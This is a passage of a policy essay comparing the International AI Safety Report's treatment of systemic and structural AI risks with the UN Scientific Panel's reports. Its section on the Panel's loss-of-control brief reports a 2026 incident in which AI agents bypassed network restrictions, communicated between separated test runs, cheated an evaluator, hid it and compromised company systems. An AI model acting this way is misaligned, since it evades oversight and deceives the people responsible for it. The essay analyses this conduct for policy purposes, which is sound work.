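The environment has lost the most coverage. It had 11 pages in the 2025 edition, while the UN report has one paragraph on it among the security findings and another in a list of evidence gaps. The second paragraph says that standard ways of measuring AI's environmental effects over its whole life cycle are still lacking. By Bengio and colleagues' own argument about thin evidence, that would be a reason to cover the subject. The UN report has even less on creators' objections to the use of their work, and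 the nearest passage is a remark that AI-mediated news may hurt journalism's finances.

The Panel covers concentration of power better, at least on the economic side. Single suppliers hold 80% or more of the world market at several steps in making AI chips, including chip design and the machines that print the chips. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The Panel then moves quickly to the danger of regulatory capture and authoritarianism, without explaining in detail how market dominance would turn into political control.

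The two reports also overlap a good deal. Both cover cyberattacks, manipulation, AI companions and loss of control, and both contrast falling employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect. The UN Panel adopts the phrase "evidence dilemma", citing the 2026 edition. The overlap has some value, since officials in countries that had no part in the International AI Safety Report may trust a UN body more. But it takes up space in the UN Panel's short report, which was supposed to cover the wider issues.

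The UN Panel also does not promise to cover everything the International AI Safety Report leaves out. Its executive summary says it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. Neither body has published a list of which subjects each will cover. The argument that the two reports complement each other is therefore sound for languages and children, partly sound for privacy and market concentration, and weak for copyright and the environment.

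### A first brief on loss of control

The UN Panel can fill gaps through thematic briefs, which it may prepare on issues of concern "as it deems necessary", according to the United Nations. The July report named several possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. The first brief, published in September 2026, covered loss of control, which already had a section in the International AI Safety Report.

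The list of subjects was open-ended, and an incident at OpenAI that summer prompted the choice. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's summary of the brief, agents bypassed network restrictions during the company's cybersecurity training and evaluations, and communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

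In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio repeated researchers' long-standing warning that people could lose control of an AI system that has a misaligned goal, one that conflicts with human intentions, and is both able and free to pursue it. He said all three conditions had now been met outside the laboratory. The Panel's "default interpretation" of the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that today's training methods may lead agents to pursue their own goals, break safety rules they know about, and hide what they have done.

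The brief doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its definition is also looser than the one in the 2026 edition. The Panel counts any situation in which humans can't "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, whereas Bengio and colleagues require that a system operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An incident that people eventually stop could meet the Panel's definition but not the 2026 edition's, so officials who read both documents need to check which definition applies.

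Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the brief out of concern for corporate accountability. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they ask why the Panel chose this case and treated agents as a new class of risk. They see the case as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. On their account, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They prefer to rely on corporate liability, which gives governments grounds to act without settling whether catastrophe is likely.

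Tucker and colleagues also object to language that attributes motives to software, such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. The brief has a disclaimer that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but they consider it inadequate because the rest of the text doesn't keep to it.

Tucker and colleagues' objection to the framing is stronger than their account of the incident. An agent that takes harmful shortcuts to a goal is close to what the Panel means by a misaligned one, so the two sides largely agree about what happened and differ in emphasis. The Panel did mention neglected cybersecurity, and in its disclaimer it traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". It also discussed liability, but noted problems such as proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one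 firm to pay. These problems complicate the alternative that Tucker and colleagues prefer but don't rule it out.

The July report had drawn a similar complaint. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that policies based on this definition will leave them out too. Salvaggio approves of one sentence in the report, which says that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, but thinks much of the rest undermines it.

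These criticisms bear on the complementarity argument because a reader might expect the UN Panel to take up the questions of fairness and accountability that the International AI Safety Report left aside. The Panel has done so in places, but it chose a subject the report already covered for its first brief, even though it has a wider remit and had yet to cover the environment or child safety. That choice is easy to defend given the events of that summer, but it also suggests that urgent frontier risks can crowd out other subjects even in a body set up to cover both.

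### Subjects that neither body covers

Military competition is the clearest gap. The General Assembly resolution that created the UN Panel limits it to "the non-military domain", so it can't assess an arms race between states. The Bletchley Declaration contains no such limit. If the two bodies divided the work, military competition would fall to the International AI Safety Report, which has no section on it. The UN Panel does mention a "race to the bottom" between companies and countries, in a single sentence.

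The gradual loss of human influence is missing for a different reason, since no rule keeps either body from assessing it. The UN Panel says that how individual use of AI leads to effects on society as a whole "remains poorly understood", and that existing evidence consists of snapshots that don't show the cumulative trajectory. Bengio and colleagues say much the same about their own evidence on autonomy. If a report is most valuable where scientists know least, this subject should be among the International AI Safety Report's top priorities.

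Some other subjects are not fully covered by either body, though neither has excluded them. Neither report explains at length how a small group could use control of AI to gain political power, or what creators lose when developers train on their work. The two reports together contain less on the environment than the 2025 edition did.

The UN Panel may fill some of these gaps. It has said it will deepen its evidence base, and it still plans a brief on the environment. Its next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all countries, to be held in New York in May 2027.

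According to Digital Watch, Bengio pledged in February 2026 to continue supporting scientific assessments like the International AI Safety Report, but this does not commit the next edition to any particular scope. The first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. If the third follows at a similar interval, it will appear before the UN Panel's next annual report, and its writers will again have to guess what the panel will cover.

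## The case for putting structural risks first

A structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives and relations among people, companies or states, and it can arise even when nobody misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. Military competition and the gradual loss of human influence are examples, and neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel covers them properly. Some of these changes could affect nearly everyone and be hard to undo. If so, a category meant for society-wide risks should arguably put structural risks first. However, labour markets are the only clear example with a section in the Safety Report's 2026 edition.

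### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the website Lawfare. They objected to sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents because both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, when a person abuses a system or a system fails. Policymakers then look for remedies at that step, such as punishing culprits or writing ethical guidelines for engineers, and may miss earlier causes.

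Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking train schedules meant that European armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The account holds that this pushed governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves into a large war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

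Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rough test is to ask what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but in a structural case the danger would stay about the same, because anyone else in that position would face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

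AI could increase structural risks in several ways. A nuclear-armed state deters attack only if some of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI helped an enemy track the state's submarines and missiles, the state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention that AI could lead to monopolies by favouring big companies, to job losses by making machines more attractive than workers, and to the erosion of privacy by making personal data easier to collect and sell.

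Existing structural pressures also affect how people build AI, and they can cause accidents, as when a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

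Structural risk therefore overlaps with the other two classes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, considers reserving the term for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but says that such a category "would have vague boundaries". Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of a structural "perspective" that complements the other two. Such a perspective can be useful for every risk in a report, including those that a structural category would have to leave out.

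### From "structural" to "systemic"

The International AI Safety Report's categories look a lot like these three. Malicious use is close to misuse, malfunctions are close to accidents, and systemic risks take the place of structural ones. The resemblance doesn't show that Bengio borrowed the scheme. Dafoe informally reviewed the 2026 edition, but the categories were almost two years old by then.

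The two schemes differ most in their last class. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define theirs by the incentives and relations that produce a harm, while the 2026 edition's main definition depends on whether the harm results from widespread deployment. The table applies both to some examples.

| Case | Structural risk | Systemic risk, by the 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Employers replace translators because AI is cheaper | Yes | Yes |
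| A few firms dominate because AI favours large companies | Yes | Yes, though the edition has no section on it |
| Doctors get worse at detecting tumours after months of AI support | Mostly no, since the change is in individual skill | Yes |
| A state fears a first strike because AI can track its submarines | Yes | Doubtful, since this requires neither general-purpose AI nor wide use |
| Engineers disable a car's emergency brake to keep up with competitors | Yes, as a cause | No, since a crash would count as a malfunction |

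Changing the category from "structural" to "systemic" allows it to include harms that many individuals suffer separately, but makes it harder to include dangerous relations between a few powerful actors. For example, two states could enter an arms race over systems that hardly anyone else uses.

Other writers use "systemic" in a sense closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, applies the term to harms that emerge gradually as many AI systems affect markets, democratic institutions and social structures. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review that began with 1,781 documents, found that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. In a lecture titled *2025 AI Safety Report*, Ali Knott, a computer scientist in Wellington, summarised the 2025 edition's category as risks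 that arise from "side-effects" and not from use. Bengio and colleagues could therefore cover structural risks without renaming the category, though they would have to loosen the requirement that AI be widely deployed.

### The argument from scale and irreversibility

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for putting structural risks first in the International AI Safety Report, but the parts are available in the literature. It has four premises:

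1. AI can harm society by changing incentives and relations, without misuse or malfunction.
2. Some of these changes would affect nearly everyone.
3. Some of them may be hard to reverse.
4. A category for societal risks should give priority to the largest and least reversible ones.

Job losses make it easy to accept that harm can occur without misuse or malfunction, but it is harder to accept that nobody is responsible. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on a post about existential risk, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents". To Shah, "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The label could therefore excuse a company that worked hard to build a monopoly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe partly avoid this problem because their remedies include regulation and legal liability,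 which change incentives by holding companies to account.

There is fairly good evidence that AI is used on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably under 10% does. But structural effects also reach people who never use AI, such as a call-centre worker whose foreign client automates the job.

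However, scale doesn't distinguish structural risks from other risks, since carbon emissions also affect everyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural risks include monopoly and the erosion of privacy, and the 2026 report dropped its sections on both. Anyone persuaded by their account should therefore want part of the 2025 category restored.

The argument depends most on irreversibility, for which there is the least evidence. People usually correct harmful changes by voting, striking or spending their money elsewhere. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken these controls as it replaces human labour and thought. People would then lose both their influence and the means of regaining it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post on their work, describes feedback loops that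 may limit both resistance and repair, and could leave humanity permanently displaced. The mechanism is coherent, but nobody has yet observed a society losing control in this way.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were more hopeful about collective remedies. They cited the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as cases where states contained a technology's side effects "at least for a while". Such agreements can reduce some structural dangers, but they can also fail, as the missile treaty did when the United States left it in 2002.

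The premise about priority only ranks risks within the systemic category. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI could be just as large and irreversible, and the OpenAI incident of 2026 is more direct evidence about loss of control than anyone has about irreversible structural change. So the argument doesn't justify giving those subjects fewer pages. It is a stronger argument for putting structural risks ahead of the individual harms in the human autonomy section. A doctor who has become worse at spotting tumours can presumably recover the skill by practising without AI, but workers can't recover lost bargaining power that way.

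A dedicated section might also keep readers from overlooking structural risks that span several specialisms. Kulveit argues in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* that people who study one social system tend to assume the others will keep humans in power, although several could fail together. Kulveit has also noticed listeners shifting their attention to more familiar AI risks. These are personal impressions, but if they are right, readers could easily miss the structural material that the 2026 edition spreads over its chapters on jobs, autonomy and risk management.

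Such a section would need evidence from outside computer science. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join AI policy work because many of them study how bad outcomes happen without anyone wanting them. The 2026 edition had some of this expertise, since its senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist Helen Margetts.

### Safety researchers on the report

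Safety researchers have published few judgements of the International AI Safety Report, and hardly any of its systemic risk category. A LessWrong post on Bengio's interim report called it "a pretty good summary" of the field and about as close to expert consensus as anyone was likely to get. The post was praising the whole report, so we can't infer whether its author thought the six systemic subjects were the right ones.

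In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the report's second edition, Bengio worried that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and that politicians could use it to strengthen their hold on power. He thought the media and the public pay too little attention to such dangers. He wasn't criticising the report, but the second edition has no section on either danger.

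Commentators have praised research on structural risks more than they have discussed the report's treatment of them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Kulveit and colleagues' attempt at the argument "excellent all around" and said he had been trying to make a version of it himself with little success. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises their paper as a "nice lens" on the role of structure and competition in both misalignment and power concentration. Neither piece reviews the report, but both suggest that some readers would welcome a section on structural risks.

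The silence may partly be because many likely reviewers worked on the 2026 edition. Its writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of Kulveit's co-authors; Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches AI and concentration of power; and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter. People with a strong interest in structural risks could therefore have raised them during drafting, but their involvement doesn't show what they asked for.

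### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of the reasoning behind the structural case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which took time to spread through the economy and stayed under human control. Both contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Kapoor was in the writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

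They do agree that society-wide risks deserve priority, including job losses, inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance, entrenched discrimination and the decline of the free press. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these are "far more important than the catastrophic ones". A report based on their view would probably give more space to systemic risks than to loss of control, and include some of the present-day harms that the 2026 edition dropped.

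They disagree about how severe the harm could be. They consider these risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential", since AI would mostly amplify instabilities that societies already have. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, because it brought harsh working conditions and exploitation but also provoked political movements in response. The comparison is less reassuring if AI replaces workers on a large scale. Strikes gave workers leverage because factory owners needed their labor, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that owners of AI systems won't need it.

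Even if AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it could do great structural harm. Railways were an ordinary technology by 1914, and they may still have contributed to the outbreak of war. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, so they don't dispute the example of nuclear deterrence. They concede that regulators have done worse with social media than with cars or aircraft, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Most structural harms would also be hard to trace.

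Neither Zwetsloot nor Dafoe seems to have replied to the essay. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That is logically sound, since a slow start is compatible with an unprecedented result. But the response also urges the United States and the West to keep control of the technology's direction, which is the kind of competitive thinking that worries people who study structural risk.

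Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to ranking structural risks by multiplying their size by their probability. They argue that no set of similar past events or precise model supports estimates of AI risk, so forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. They call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that its true level is zero, and they put catastrophic misalignment in this group. The permanent loss of human influence seems speculative in the same way, whereas job losses in particular occupations do not. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a precise ranking but a weaker reason to omit a subject, because Bengio and colleagues include risks without claiming that they are likely.

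The disagreement also affects policy. Governments could try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this would reduce competition and leave many applications dependent on the same model. A measure against misuse can therefore create a structural risk, and an official who has read about biological weapons but not market concentration may see only the benefits.

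They prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that restrictions could buy a few months at most, and that governments should invest in defences such as security testing for hospitals and better screening of synthetic biology orders. The 2026 edition also has a section on resilience. These defences suit sudden shocks like a cyberattack or an outbreak better than a slow shift of bargaining power from workers to owners. Their 2025 essay includes protecting the free press and equitable labour markets under resilience, but only as broad aims.

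Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have underinvested in resilience, which requires many agencies and decision-makers to act together. They say decades of accumulating veto points and procedures have made that difficult in the United States. This explanation is structural, because replacing one official wouldn't change much. It also somewhat supports the worry about irreversibility, since a government that struggles to prepare for shocks may struggle even more to reverse a slow change that benefits powerful companies.

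## Whether the listed risks are of one kind

The seven subjects in the International AI Safety Report's systemic risk category differ in when the harm begins, how many systems it takes to cause it, and whether one failure makes others worse. Anyone who ranks these risks, whether or not they put structural ones first, assumes that the risks can be compared despite these differences.

### Three questions for each risk

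The 2026 edition's definition depends on widespread deployment, so one way to apply it is to ask whether a harm would still occur if hardly anyone used the technology. It also helps to ask whether one isolated system, with few users and nothing else depending on it, could cause the harm. The answers can differ. For example, the R&D divide begins before anyone deploys a model, but no single system creates it. The definition doesn't mention that some harms make each other worse while others only add up, a difference that matters for anyone trying to prevent them. The table lists market concentration and single points of failure separately, although the 2025 edition covered them in one section.

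| Risk | Needs widespread deployment? | Could one isolated system cause it? | Do harms interact or add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Yes, for wages and employment overall | No, though one employer can replace its staff | Interact |
| R&D divide | No, it starts with who can afford to train models | No | Interact, as talent moves to where the computing power is |
| Market concentration | Partly, since having many users strengthens a firm's lead | No | Interact |
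| Single points of failure | Yes, of the same component | No, since others must depend on it | Interact |
| Environment | No, training alone uses energy and water | Yes, on a small or local scale | Mostly add up |
| Privacy | No | Yes | Mostly add up |
| Copyright | No, copying comes before release | Yes | Mostly add up |
| Human autonomy | No, for effects on individuals | Yes | Mostly add up |

Only labour markets and single points of failure clearly meet the definition and also involve harms that interact. Most of the other risks would qualify under a looser reading. Malicious use covers harm that someone intends, and malfunctions cover harm from systems that fail, so "systemic" could mean any remaining risk. The environment would then qualify because a data centre uses water even when it works properly, and copyright because a developer can copy a novel without malice or error. This reading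 is probably the best defence of the category as a whole, but risks left over from two other categories needn't have much in common.

Labour markets fit the category well because wages across an occupation fall only when many employers change what they do. Bengio cites a study of an online labour platform which found that, four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs had dropped by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. One product caused this, but it was hardly an isolated one. The effects also interact, sometimes helpfully, since productivity gains can raise demand for work that AI can't yet do. The 2025 section on labour also covers software that monitors workers and sets their workload, which fits less well because one employer with one system can harm its staff that way.

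The R&D divide is harder to defend under the deployment wording. It includes "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour of people who collect and label training data. These workers are often in poorer countries, and sometimes they handle graphic material that traumatises them. That harm occurs before the public can use the model. One defence of the classification is that the divide turns into dependence only once countries rely on models built elsewhere.

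Market concentration is more a cause of harm than a harm in itself. A company with many users can spread its costs more widely and collect more data for its next model, so deployment strengthens its lead. But the interim report had a separate section for cross-cutting risk factors, and market concentration could have gone there.

### Privacy and copyright

In 2025 Bengio divided privacy risks into three groups, none of which needs widespread deployment. Training risks, such as leaks of memorised details, resemble malfunctions because the developer didn't intend them, and a single user of one model can cause a leak.

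Use risks arise when a system mishandles information people give it. An AI medical assistant, for example, might expose part of a patient's record while searching the web for advice. This too looks like a malfunction or a security failure.

The third group, intentional harm, is malicious use almost by definition. Someone can use AI to identify a person from their writing style or infer their medical conditions. Removing names from a text offers limited protection, since the remaining text can often still reveal details such as drug habits.

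The scenario that best supports calling privacy risks systemic gets barely more than a sentence in the 2025 edition. If AI systems become hard to tell apart from people online, websites may need to check that their visitors are human, and mass identification would then make surveillance easier. This would happen without any system failing or leaking anything, and even people who never use AI would lose some anonymity. Mass surveillance by a state is less clearly systemic, because one government with one capable system could carry it out.

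Copyright risks can similarly arise during training or after release. Copying books to train a model may infringe copyright even if the developer never releases the model. A released model can also reproduce a memorised chapter, much as it might leak a medical record.

The systemic part of the copyright risk is how other people respond to the copying. The barriers that websites put up against AI companies' crawlers also obstruct price catalogues, accessibility tools and security applications. According to Bengio, these barriers may remain even after the courts have settled the copyright cases. This harm spreads to people who had no part in the dispute, and no single developer can undo it. It still begins with data collection, so it fits the glossary definitions, which include AI development, better than it fits the 2026 footnote. A section on the shrinking open web would belong in the category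 more clearly than one on infringement.

### Harms that add up

Environmental damage can also begin before deployment. Meta estimated that training the four models in its Llama 3 family emitted the equivalent of 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which Bengio compares to a year's energy use by 1,484 average American homes. No single training run makes much difference to the climate, so the problem is the combined emissions of many runs.

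The best argument for calling the environmental risk systemic is the rebound effect. More efficient chips and software make AI cheaper, people then use more of it, and total energy use may rise. No single developer controls that response. But the rebound effect mainly explains why greater efficiency may fail to reduce emissions, and total emissions are still just the sum of what each source emits.

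Most of the evidence on human autonomy is about harms to individuals. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited data from OpenAI suggesting that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. They put this at roughly 490,000 people, but say there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Even if chatbots caused every case, halving the number of users would roughly halve the crises, and one person's crisis wouldn't usually cause another's.

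Loss of skill is more plausibly systemic, because the harm can depend on how many people lose the skill. If most doctors in a region got worse at finding tumours without AI, few could take over when the system failed. But a doctor could also lose the skill in the only hospital that uses the system, so this harm doesn't need widespread deployment either.

Harms that only add up can still be very serious. Bengio cites evidence that involuntary job loss raises a person's risk of death by 50% to 100% in the following year. A government would have good reason to act on many such losses even if none of them affected the others.

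### Ten hospitals

To see what interaction changes, suppose ten hospitals each face a 1% chance per day that their AI fails. They could use ten independent systems, or share one system that fails for all of them at once.

If the ten hospitals use independent systems, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. On average, this would happen once in a period far longer than the age of the universe. If they share one system, the chance is 0.01, or about once every hundred days. The expected number of hospital failures is the same in both cases, at 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per day.

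| | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻² |

The two arrangements have the same expected number of failures, so they would have the same expected harm if harm were proportional to that number. The shared system also has fewer days with any failure. Independent systems may still be safer, because harm may grow faster than the number of hospitals affected. A single failed hospital can send its patients to the other nine, which is impossible when all ten fail. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm would be 0.109 per day with independent systems and 1 with the shared one, about nine times as much.

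A small shared weakness is also enough to make the systems' failures dependent. Suppose a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from a flaw common to all ten systems. The chance that all ten fail is then about 10⁻³, much closer to the chance with a single shared system than with ten independent ones. Buying from ten suppliers therefore helps less than it seems to if, as Bengio and colleagues warn, separately developed models have similar weaknesses.

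This is roughly the difference between aggregate harm and systemic harm in the financial sense. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* describes the financial meaning as the potential collapse of a whole financial system through interconnected failures. The shared hospital system fits part of that description, because one fault disrupts every hospital at once, but it lacks contagion, in which one failure causes the next. For example, after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Contagion could occur among hospitals if patients from a closed one overwhelmed its neighbours, whose staff then had no time to check their own AI's output.

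Single points of failure come closest, of all the risks listed in either edition, to systemic risk in the financial sense. Labour market risks may also qualify, since workers who lose income spend less and other businesses then lose customers. The environmental risks and most of the risks to privacy and human autonomy are aggregate harms. Bengio and colleagues therefore removed the clearest example of systemic risk from the systemic category when they moved single points of failure to the chapter on risk management.

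The financial sense also covers some risks that the report classifies elsewhere. If most employers in a city use the same hiring tool, most of them will turn away an applicant whom it wrongly rejects. The 2025 edition treats bias as a malfunction, which correctly describes the fault in the tool but leaves out the effect of so many employers using it.

### Other classifications

Risto Uuk and colleagues produced *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* by reviewing academic literature. They searched three databases for AI terms combined with phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential harm" and "societal impact". The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers screened the titles and abstracts and kept 112, of which 86 passed a closer check. From these 86, Uuk and colleagues drew up 13 categories of systemic risk and a separate list of 50 sources,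 meaning factors that contribute to the risks.

Uuk and colleagues based this first version of the taxonomy on a rapid review and did not judge how plausible each risk is. They adopted the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk and took some of their search terms from the Act, so we can't treat the taxonomy as independent support for the EU's approach. Searching for "existential" and "catastrophic" risks also made them likely to find loss of control and weapons, which each have a category in the taxonomy.

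Separating risks from their sources is still useful. The taxonomy lists automation bias, dependence on particular providers and races between developers as sources. The International AI Safety Report listed provider dependence under systemic risks in 2025 and automation bias in 2026, alongside the harms they might cause. Its writers presumably knew the distinction by 2026, since Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers that year, was also an author of the taxonomy.

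The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks drawn from many existing frameworks. Peter Slattery, another author of the taxonomy, launched it with colleagues in 2024. The repository classifies each risk by cause and by subject. The causal classification includes whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. The subject classification has seven domains, which had 24 subdomains by 2025. None of the domains is called "systemic", and the closest is socioeconomic and environmental harms.

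The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has more practical force, because companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The International AI Safety Report places all of these under malicious use or malfunctions.

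The two meanings of "systemic" are almost opposite. The EU AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, while the 2026 International AI Safety Report's glossary excludes risks that come "directly from AI capabilities". A model that helps someone make a pathogen therefore poses a systemic risk under the Act but a malicious use risk in the report.

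The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it, along with other risks to fundamental rights, to a list that companies only had to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The text of the Act gave them a good argument, because its definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. The final Code kept the four named risks but tells companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

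| Subject | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Taxonomy, 2024 | MIT repository | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Systemic risk | No category; surveillance is a source | Shares a domain with security | An example of a further risk to consider |
| Copyright | Systemic risk | In neither list | No subdomain; closest to the devaluation of human effort | Separate chapter, for all general-purpose models |
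| Power | Market concentration only | Own category, covering military, economic and political power | Subdomain of socioeconomic harms | An example of a further risk to consider |
| Competition | Obstacle to risk management | Arms races under security; development races as a source | Subdomain of socioeconomic harms | Not one of the four named risks |

Copyright is the only risk the International AI Safety Report has listed that none of the other three classifications treats as systemic. The Code makes it a legal duty for developers, which seems a better fit for a question about who may copy what. The report has never given concentration of power a heading, but the taxonomy and the MIT repository both do. Bringing the report closer to these lists would mean adding concentration of power before restoring copyright. Agreement between the taxonomy and the repository is only weak evidence, though,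 because they share an author and both compile other people's work.

### The practical cost of a mixed category

A badly sorted list of risks can do harm by leading people to the wrong remedy. Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that "defence-in-depth", or layering several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, "may play less of a role in managing systemic risks" than in managing accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. This claim covers the whole category, so it could mislead people in this way if the category is badly sorted.

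The International AI Safety Report cites no study for this claim, and other parts of the report are hard to reconcile with it. A table in the same section lists defence-in-depth among methods designed to help with many types of risk, including systemic ones. The cross-referenced section on societal resilience calls resilience a form of defence-in-depth. The claim is probably meant to be about safeguards around a model and its supply chain, in which case it needs to be checked for each risk separately.

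Layering safeguards works when there is a bad event to stop and the safeguards fail independently. Three filters that each miss 10% of leaks would together miss only 0.1%, unless they tend to miss the same leaks. Layering suits privacy leaks well because a developer can remove personal details before training, limit memorisation during training, and filter the model's outputs. Filters can also catch some copied text, though it is hard to decide when two passages are too similar.

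Filters don't help a translator who loses work to AI, because the harm comes from the system working well enough to satisfy the client. When hospitals share a model that is a single point of failure, adding safeguards to it makes an outage less likely but still leaves every hospital dependent on it. The hospitals also need a backup from another supplier, or staff who can work without AI.

The claim is right about labour markets, partly right about single points of failure and wrong about leaked training data. An official who applied it to the 2025 list would wrongly conclude that layered safeguards can do little for privacy. The 2025 edition partly guards against this kind of mistake by directing readers to monitoring and technical privacy methods at the end of its privacy section. A reader who looked up one risk would therefore find suitable remedies whatever its category.

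The mistake is less likely with the shorter 2026 list, but human autonomy is still a mixed case. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff trust AI too much, and designs that make people think before accepting a suggestion. A hospital could use both with a single system. Neither would do much for someone who is emotionally dependent on a companion app at home.

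The category can also obscure who should act. Calling a risk systemic suggests that governments should handle it, which is reasonable when the remedy is unemployment insurance but understates developers' responsibility when their models leak medical records. The resilience section helps little here, since its table of measures has rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and synthetic media, but none for jobs or autonomy. Its text does suggest measures for workers, including unemployment insurance, retraining and monitoring which skills are at risk, although the labour section reports mixed results from studies of retraining.

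These drawbacks are modest because the report's categories create no legal duties. The EU's list does, so moving discrimination changed what companies had to assess.

Bengio and colleagues could keep the category and fix most of the problem by stating for each risk whether the harm starts before or after deployment, as the MIT repository does, and whether failures interact or only add up. An official could then see that a second supplier might keep hospitals open during an outage but would not help translators.

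## Gradual loss of human influence

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any group planning to seize power. The hypothesis fits the systemic risk category better than most subjects that have had a section there, because it depends on widespread deployment and because losses of influence in one part of society cause losses in others. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers it in a few sentences.

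### How people could lose influence

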